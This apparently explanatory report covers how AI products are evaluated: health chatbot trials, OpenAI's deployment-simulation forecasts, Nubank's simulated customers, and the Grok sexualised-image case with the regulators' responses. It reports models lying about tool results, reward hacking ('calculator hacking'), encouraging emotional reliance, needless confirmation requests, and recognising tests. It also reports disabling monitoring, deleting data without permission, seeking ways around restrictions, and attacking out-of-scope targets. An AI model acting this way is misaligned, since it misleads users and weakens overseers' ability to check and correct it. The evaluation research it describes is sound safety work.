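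Google health researchers Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. They consider complaints unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI in health, and want developers to look actively for failures. Ideally, they write, monitoring would include users' health outcomes, but separate organisations often hold the records, and privacy makes them hard to combine.

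### People do worse than the models they consult

Even a chatbot with perfect triage could fail if patients left out a symptom or ignored its advice. The Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* measured this by testing language models alone, with members of the public, and with simulated patients. Participants read a medical scenario and had to work out what might be wrong and what the person should do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models or to a control group that used whatever sources they liked.

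When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

A test of medical knowledge would have missed two problems. Most of the models' ability to identify the illness was lost in the conversation, partly because people described their symptoms incompletely. The models were also much worse at deciding what to do than at naming the illness, even when they were given all the facts. ChatGPT Health showed the second problem when it recognised early ketoacidosis but still recommended waiting.

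When language models played the patient, they did better than the human participants and, like the simulated users in Huang's study, poorly predicted how real people would behave.

Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the Oxford study to argue that their test was conservative, because real patients would supply less complete information than their written cases did. This is plausible, but it leaves out the follow-up questions a chatbot could ask in a real conversation. The Oxford study also included a comparison group without a chatbot, which the Mount Sinai test lacked. People in that group made many wrong decisions too. If someone with worsening asthma would otherwise have waited a week, advice to see a doctor within two days is an improvement, though still dangerous.

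Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom-checking platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. The result concerns one specialised tool and can't be carried over to general chatbots, but it is evidence against assuming that people will always misuse AI health advice.

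### What a test before release would need

The Oxford study suggests that a developer should compare the decisions people make using its product with those similar people make without it. After the Mount Sinai study, John Mafi, a primary care physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, similarly called for a controlled trial to establish that the benefits outweigh the harms. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that health chatbots may need an official safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do.

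A trial with ordinary patients would contain few emergencies, so the developer would also need to recruit people to act out dangerous cases. These should include illnesses that become emergencies gradually, since ChatGPT Health handled obvious emergencies well. The participants should describe the symptoms in their own words. Physicians should then judge what each participant decides to do, without knowing which source that person used. The developer should set the highest acceptable rate of missed emergencies before it sees the results.

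Cheaper tests can come first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose conversations in which the researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so that the chatbot can ask its questions and every model gets the same information. Replaying past conversations, which OpenAI has tried for other kinds of misbehaviour, would include real patients' wording but couldn't show how those patients would respond to a new answer. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend ending with pilots or a staged release, and want developers to set pass marks to suit each product's risks.

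Google has already tested a chatbot with real patients. In a study in The Lancet, 98 patients of a Boston clinic described their symptoms to it up to five days before an appointment, while doctors followed the conversations live. Its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

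This is a sensible way to learn from real use, because a doctor can step in before a mistake does harm. But by the rule of three, 98 conversations without a safety stop are still compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. The patients already had appointments, so the chatbot didn't have to decide whether they needed one. The study had no comparison group and took place at a single hospital, and Google's parent company funded it.

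### Good scores and disappointing results in other fields

The gap between test scores and practical benefit is not peculiar to medicine. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which AI systems did well on standard tests but disappointed in use. They found three recurring reasons:

- The test measured something easier than the real goal. Programming assistants scored well on whether their code worked, for example, but nearly 40% of the solutions in one study contained security weaknesses.
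- The test stopped too soon. Students often completed tasks better with an AI tool without remembering more later or being able to apply what they had done to new problems.
- An average concealed failures for particular groups or places, as when an image classifier learned accidental features of its data.

The collection can't show how often good scores mislead, because Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for cases where they had. It also includes older systems that don't generate text or images, such as a widely used program for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. That program did well in its developer's validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in use. This result is a useful warning about evaluation, but it isn't evidence about chatbots.

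Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring usefulness as the change in what a person can do, and reporting results separately for different kinds of user. The baseline is either what the same person could do before using the system or what they can do without it, depending on the question. The chatbots in the Oxford study brought no measurable benefit over what people could do without them.

Such studies are slow and expensive, and a model may be out of date before a long one ends. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users to get quicker estimates, but only after checking the simulations against real people, and they would not let a simulation alone justify a release. They agree that monitoring after release is essential, but it detects harmful products only once people are using them. It may also show that patients are being harmed without showing whether the cause is the model, the clinician's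 use of it or the hospital's routines.

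## OpenAI's attempt to forecast misbehaviour before release

Before releasing a model, OpenAI has tried to learn some of what monitoring would reveal afterwards by having the model respond in conversations that people had with an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and tests it with data from four releases. The researchers work at OpenAI. Two of them, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, also worked on the 2024 experiment in which models learned to manipulate simulated users.

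### How the simulation works

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix a grading instruction for each kind. Another AI model then grades the replies, and the share that fail is the forecast.
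5. If the company releases the model, the researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

The conversations are a random sample of ordinary use, so the failure rate, unlike a red team's success rate, estimates how common the misbehaviour is. The developer also doesn't have to imagine every question that might cause trouble, because the test questions come from users.

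Each simulation stops after one reply because the user's next message was a response to the older model. In preliminary experiments, longer simulations didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But one reply is a poor test of a fault that builds up slowly. The earlier replies in a long conversation all come from the older model, so the simulation can't show whether the new model would have drawn the user into a delusion over 50 messages.

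### One forecast in numbers

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason at length before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine are forms of deception.

One of the nine is lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool such as a web search returned, or inventing a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65.0 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI forecast the rate for GPT-5.4 by having it answer old GPT-5.2 conversations, where it lied about tools in 198.2 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate after release was 206.8. The forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of 1.04, while assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2.

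This is a valuable thing to know in advance, because users usually can't see what a tool returned and so can't complain that the model misreported it. Other forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse. The table gives seven of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
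| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The miss on emotional reliance is worrying because it is one of the listed faults closest to the harm done by the sycophantic update of April 2025. Sycophancy isn't on the list, so a simulation using these 20 kinds of fault would have caught that update only if the audit had identified sycophancy as a new fault.

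### How often the forecasts were right

When deciding whether to release a model, the developer first wants to know whether a fault will become more or less common. To predict this, Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that distortions common to both would largely cancel out. They then compared the results with those of OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Those tests cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, all nine involving harmful content.

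Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the prevalence of one of these nine kinds of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

Much of the difference between 92% and 54% comes from extremist content. It accounted for three of the difficult prompts' six misses, because no model had failed any of the extremism tests and the tests therefore predicted no direction of change. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven, a gap that could easily be chance. When prevalence changed less than 1.5-fold, simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in nine, so neither did much better than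 guessing. The researchers also made the forecasts for two of the three releases in retrospect.

Simulation can also forecast how common a fault will be, which the difficult prompts can do only indirectly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a fault with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are hundreds of times more common than others, and a forecaster who repeated the previous model's rates would probably get a high correlation too.

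### The claim that failed

The researchers had foreseen this objection. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, they publicly registered the claim that simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change, along with the test they would use. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two times in three.

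Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but the test also took account of the size of the errors. If a fault occurs at rate *q* and the forecast was *p*, the forecast's score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and lower is better. A twofold error adds roughly 100 times as much to the score for a fault that occurs 300 times in 100,000 as for one that occurs three times, so a few common faults decided the outcome. Simulation lost most on untrue statements of fact, whose rate was forecast to halve but rose by a fifth. It would have come out slightly ahead if that kind were excluded, and far behind if its success on lying about tools were excluded instead.

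Simulation may do better when prevalence changes more, which is when forecasts matter more. It came closer than the assumption of no change for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose prevalence changed at least 1.5-fold, and for three of the nine that changed less. But a developer doesn't know before release which kinds will change.

The researchers also preregistered the prediction that simulation would beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts. It did for six of nine kinds of misbehaviour (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation.

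OpenAI also disclosed that it registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and that these supported neither claim (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13). After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, still without having seen the results. The figures in the table come from these later forecasts, which are a fair test of the method, but OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

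### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error concerned a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The answer may well be right, but the user is misled about where it came from. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the fault had nearly disappeared, when its rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2.

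To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. Because users' requests were the same, any gap between the simulated and real rates must come from the simulated environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software from the one that serves users, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

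OpenAI also says that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This is plausible, because the fault was the most common misaligned behaviour in that release and would have appeared many times in a large sample. But the researchers ran the audit after OpenAI already knew about the fault, and they had only this one new fault to look for. They call the result limited evidence. The later forecast weakens that evidence further, because a simulation that makes one fault look 21 times rarer than it is could miss the next one entirely.

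### Which faults and users the simulation leaves out

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. That rules out only fairly common faults. A fault that occurs in one in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in such a sample, on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that they would always notice a fault that appeared ten or more times, and that there were no more than ten new kinds to find. On those assumptions, the chance that they missed any fault occurring at least once in 35,000 replies is 5% or less. A slightly rarer fault could still occur nearly 30 times a day in a product that sends a million replies a day.

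OpenAI says it can forecast misbehaviour only if it occurs in at least about one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need to simulate about 30 million conversations without seeing the disaster to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in ten million. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming for rare and severe dangers.

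Many users are missing from the sample too. The ChatGPT study covered only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, business accounts, the programming tool Codex, and everyone who reaches the models through the API, including customers of companies that have built their own products on them. For technical reasons it also excluded conversations with attached files, such as those in which someone uploads a blood test and asks what it means.

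Removing personal details can distort the results. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reported an apparent increase in fabricated facts but suspected that its anonymisation was causing false alarms. OpenAI also notes in the card that its forecasts for harmful content describe the model without the filters and other safeguards around it, so users should see fewer violations than forecast.

The company may also change the product after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. They can't separate the effects of changes in users from those of new system prompts. Either way, a forecast that is accurate on launch day may not stay accurate for long.

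### Whether models recognise the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. The clearest advantage of OpenAI's method may be that it uses real conversations, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do.

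Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a record came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test. Some of those conventional tests are bound to be recognisable, since one is a mathematics competition and others require a file called "solution.py". The results for alignment tests are more troubling, because GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that somebody was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of their samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

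Work with tools is harder to simulate, because an agent may open files, run programs and contact other systems hundreds of times in one task. Letting an untested model do this for real could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another AI model simulate the tools' responses, using the original record and a copy of the code as a guide. When a third model had to pick the real record out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time if the simulating model had worked without this guide, and 49.5% if it had worked with it. A rate of 50% would mean that the third model couldn't tell the records apart.

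The system card for GPT-6 Astra is less reassuring. OpenAI (2026) simulated Astra on 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records.

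OpenAI cautions that the original records came from several models. It gives more weight to a check in which Sol had to pick out the real record and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. That check shows how realistic the simulation looked to Sol, but Astra may notice things that Sol misses. Better evidence for the result is that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Even so, a model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

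Models sometimes suspect a test for reasons other than a flaw in the simulation. According to a reply under a forum summary that shares the study's title, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they tend to do so when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and both happen in real work.

Outside testers of Astra had the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions didn't say whether it could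 use the internet. The institute couldn't tell to what extent a suspicion that the targets weren't real had led Astra to attack them.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI now publishes simulation results in its system cards. It forecast about as much harmful content overall for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and unacceptable answers about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety bar but gave no numerical limit for sexual content, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release, as with ChatGPT Health.

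When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold. This figure measures how realistic the simulation is, but not how well it forecasts the behaviour of a new model, whose users may ask different things. OpenAI had also changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, and it promised to make such checks a priority. It needs to keep that promise, because the method is especially valuable for producing forecasts that can be publicly proven wrong, and they can't be if the company changes its measurements between the forecast and the result.

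### Updates, new products and outsiders

Deployment simulation complicates the dispute between OpenAI and the consumer organisations. It tests a new model on realistic requests without exposing anyone to the answers, which is what the organisations want from a check before release. But it works only because millions of people used an earlier model, so it also supports OpenAI's claim to learn from use.

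The method therefore suits an update better than a new kind of product. OpenAI couldn't have forecast ChatGPT's faults this way in 2022, before the public had used it. For ChatGPT Health, it could have replayed the health questions people were already asking, but these wouldn't have shown what the model does with a user's connected medical records. New abilities cause the same problem. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up, so records of those models would have been a poor guide to its behaviour. OpenAI later used replays of situations in which the model had misbehaved to test its new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

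A small company with no users has no data to replay, so the Norwegian Consumer Council's worry that large companies gain an advantage from their users' data applies to safety testing as well as to product quality.

Researchers outside OpenAI can partly substitute WildChat for the company's own data. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

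For faults such as deception, OpenAI's graders also read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see. Without it, the average error on these faults rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. An independent tester with WildChat could therefore notice a very large rise in misbehaviour but would often miss a rise of 50%. The tester would also need access to the model before its release, which only the company can give. WildChat may be a worse guide to other companies' products, because all its conversations took place with ChatGPT.

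### Nubank's simulated customers

A company can also simulate users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents on simulated customers before trying them on real ones. Some of the researchers work for Nubank and others for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

In Nubank's simulations, an AI model plays a customer with a particular problem, such as a card that hasn't arrived, and responds to whatever the agent writes. The agent receives invented results instead of using the bank's systems, so it can "reissue" a card without anything happening. Staff decide in advance what improvement they expect from a new version and what result it must achieve. Versions that pass can go on to a live A/B test. Unlike OpenAI's replays, these conversations can run for many turns and don't require past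 users, although Nubank used 4,000 real conversations to set up the simulators it studied.

The researchers tested the simulation's accuracy by comparing it with real results for four versions of an older agent, using five automated checks. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions, because unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator, in which a language model followed a short description of the customer, ranked the best version last.

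The simulated customers also wrote too much, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19 for real customers. An agent that copes with a full explanation may still fail when someone types only "card where". Alcobaça and colleagues accept such differences because they use the simulation only to choose between versions, not to forecast how often an agent will fail.

Simulation seems to have been useful for that. When Nubank developed a broader agent, three revised versions did worse in simulation than the one it had started with. A fourth cut the share of conversations needlessly passed to a human from 22.4% to 16.0%. In a live test against the older agent, the new one resolved more cases without human help, by 4.9 percentage points, and did far better in a customer survey. However, the older agent handled fewer kinds of request, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the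 simulation. The study also has no live results for the rejected versions, so one of them may have been better than it looked in simulation.

A later case, from Nubank, is more convincing. Nubank tried 29 configurations of freely available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The most promising one failed a check of how it retrieved information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. Staff rewrote its instructions to reduce these failures before any customer used it. In the live test, the share of cases resolved without human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

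The simulation didn't test the bank's real systems, so an agent could pass it and still fail in use because a database was slow or a card order didn't go through. The live trials might also miss some faults, because they measured customers' opinions and whether customers had asked for a human. Those measures are reasonable for a missing card, since customers find out whether the replacement arrives, but they would be much weaker for advice on loans or investments.

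## Grok's image editing and the European duty to assess risk first

A product can do what its user asks and still harm someone else. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures, which Grok's account posted publicly on the social network X. X, which has the same owner as xAI, was already subject to a European Union law that requires very large platforms to assess the risks of an important new function before they release it.

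### From the edit button to the restrictions

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gives the fullest official chronology, based partly on what the companies told the regulator. Users could create images through Grok's account on X from March 2025 and edit existing ones from about April. In July, xAI switched to a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face of the person in the original picture. On 23–24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button took users to Grok's website, and they could then post the result on X.

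PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that the feature let users edit another person's picture without that person's permission and without notifying them. Artists were the first to object. On 25 December, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that one artist had searched X's privacy settings and found no option that stopped other users from editing their images. Musk was meanwhile encouraging people to try the feature.

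X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December, when they learned that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent. That day, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls, with their ages estimated in the post at 12 to 16. Another post contained an admission of "lapses in safeguards", according to DW. A chatbot generates the account's posts, so they are poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

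The number of pictures rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared one that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post, and over 4.4 million more by 8 January.

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the next day that the standalone Grok app remained free. According to The Independent, X added a second restriction on 14 January, saying that nobody, including paying users, would be able to use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account did not respond to most such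 requests but still produced some revealing pictures. The restriction did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

### The estimates of scale

The New York Times team ran two AI models on 525,000 images that the account posted from 1 to 7 January. One model detected women and the other classified images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The team concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, were sexualised images of women.

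The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated a higher number. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which gives about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated more than 23,000 overall. Because that estimate rests on only 101 cases, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and this range doesn't account for any mistakes in judging age.

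CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had agreed. Its figure of 3 million is therefore not a count of victims, though it includes men and children, whom the New York Times estimate left out.

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers an overlapping period, from 25 December to 1 January. The European research group examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Using Google's Gemini model, it classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share, probably in large part because AI Forensics counted every picture of a young person and CCDH only the sexualised ones. By 13–14 January, the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10%, so limiting the function made such images much less common,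 at least where outsiders could measure them.

### X's and xAI's account

X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had deliberately circumvented the safeguards and broken the rules. They argued that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate, and that the person who instructs Grok to make an image is the one using the depicted person's data, not X or xAI. The companies had no process for obtaining the depicted person's consent. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity and, according to TechSpot, warned that people who make illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as those who upload it.

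A risk assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse. Users who made these pictures of children or unwilling adults bear some of the blame, but that doesn't excuse a company for lacking a safeguard that should have stopped them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected the companies' argument because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. In June 2026 it found that both had broken Canadian privacy law. The companies disagreed and said they were taking all reasonable steps.

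### The person harmed is not the user

The users who requested these pictures got what they asked for, so they had no reason to press thumbs-down and probably rated the pictures well if they rated them at all. Usage figures would have been just as misleading. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that a surge of traffic had brought the company its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images.

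The people in the pictures could complain only if they found out about them. One woman found out, and on 5 January she told the account to delete a sexualised picture of her immediately. By then the picture was public, and anyone could have saved a copy. If a user makes such a picture in the private app and shows it only to classmates, the victim may have nothing to report and may not know which company's product made it.

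X told the regulator that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts as child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. This number is very small, though it isn't directly comparable with the worldwide estimates, which include many legal pictures. xAI had no reliable way to produce a comparable figure for the standalone Grok service, so more than two months after it had started investigating, it couldn't say how common its product's worst failure was.

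Monitoring can find such harm, but outsiders could do it here only because the account posted its pictures publicly. Even so, X blocked AlgorithmWatch's work on AI-generated sexual images, according to *Sexualized images on X*, which Marsh wrote for the research and advocacy organisation. After the scandal, X and xAI began proactively searching their platforms for such images, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

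The slow response, however, was a bigger failure than slow detection. The companies say they knew on 28 December, and every image in CCDH's estimate dates from after that day. They took 11 days to introduce the first restriction and 17 to introduce the second. Learning from real use protects people only if the company acts on what it learns. xAI could have stopped Grok from editing photographs of people while it worked on a better solution.

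### What an assessment would have found

This risk was easy to foresee. Sites devoted to sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) had existed for years, and one of the largest held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025. An assessor of a tool that edits other people's photographs would have first considered harm to the people in them.

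A safeguard wasn't especially hard to find either, since X introduced a partial one within three weeks. It would not have stopped every attempt, but blocking most would have prevented most of the harm. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. A team that small might well have known about the danger but lacked the time or authority to do much about it.

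xAI did eventually assess Grok Imagine's effects on privacy. It finished in March 2026, eight months after the model's launch, and the Canadian regulator found that the document "did not accurately reflect" the risks, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A rule that requires only a completed document would have done little for the people in the pictures.

### The duty to assess before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms, including X, that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their service every year and before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to minors and to people's mental and physical well-being. Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable,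 proportionate and effective measures against these risks.

This duty is close to the assessment before deployment that consumer organisations demanded in 2023. It is weaker than approval regulation, because the platform judges its own risks and doesn't have to wait for permission. But it protects everyone the service might affect, including people who don't use it.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of Grok's functions, and whether it broke a duty to prepare a special risk report on them and send it to the Commission before deployment. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risks "seem to have materialised", but opening an investigation is not a finding that X broke the law. The Commission had not reached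 a decision by 3 December.

X had by then produced three annual risk reports. According to Vergnolle, none of them assessed Grok or mentioned it as a risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. The reports' coverage of child protection was mostly about minors' own access to the platform, with little that would help a child who has never used X but whose photograph is on it.

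The case may depend on whether Grok is part of X's service. X Corp. provides the version of Grok built into the platform, but xAI runs the Grok account and the standalone service, and the edit button sent users to the standalone service. xAI told the Canadian regulator that the account is in many ways "like any other user account". If the Commission accepted that, X might not have had to assess the account as one of its own functions.

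Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, and Article 34 covers both. Her reading is more convincing than the opposite one because X placed the button on its users' pictures, the account's pictures appeared in X's threads, and no ordinary user can post millions of images in nine days. The opposite reading would also let any platform avoid the duty to assess risk by moving a risky function to a sister company.

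The Commission must also decide which release required the special report. The button is the obvious candidate because it made editing a stranger's photograph easy. But the pictures that researchers counted came from the Grok account, which had been able to edit images for about eight months before their number surged. A company that judged the account by its early use might have found it fairly harmless. Article 34 concerns the *likely* impact, which an assessor has to judge from what a function can do and how many people could use it.

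### The British investigation

Britain's Online Safety Act imposes a similar duty, and the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom is investigating partly whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom welcomed X's new restrictions three days later but continued its investigation.

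According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. Ofcom then announced that its researchers would test X and Grok on X from their own accounts in February and March. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the case remains open but has narrowed to illegal content and the related complaints procedures. As of that update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding, and it promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

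The delay is partly because Ofcom has to give X a full opportunity to answer the evidence. A court can order payment firms or internet providers to stop serving a platform, but in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety concedes that this process isn't particularly fast (Griffiths, 2026). He suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom impose temporary measures in urgent cases. Such measures would have been much more useful in the first week of January than a fine a year later.

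The Canadian regulator finished in five months, but it cannot fine companies or order them to comply. It recommended that X suspend the function until it had comprehensive safeguards, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026). The companies did agree to provide quarterly reports and independent audits until they had fully resolved the problem. In June the regulator acknowledged that they had added several layers of protection, but said they had not shown that these worked.

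### What other EU law requires

Several other EU laws apply to generative AI products, some of them very recent:

| Law | Before release | After release | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
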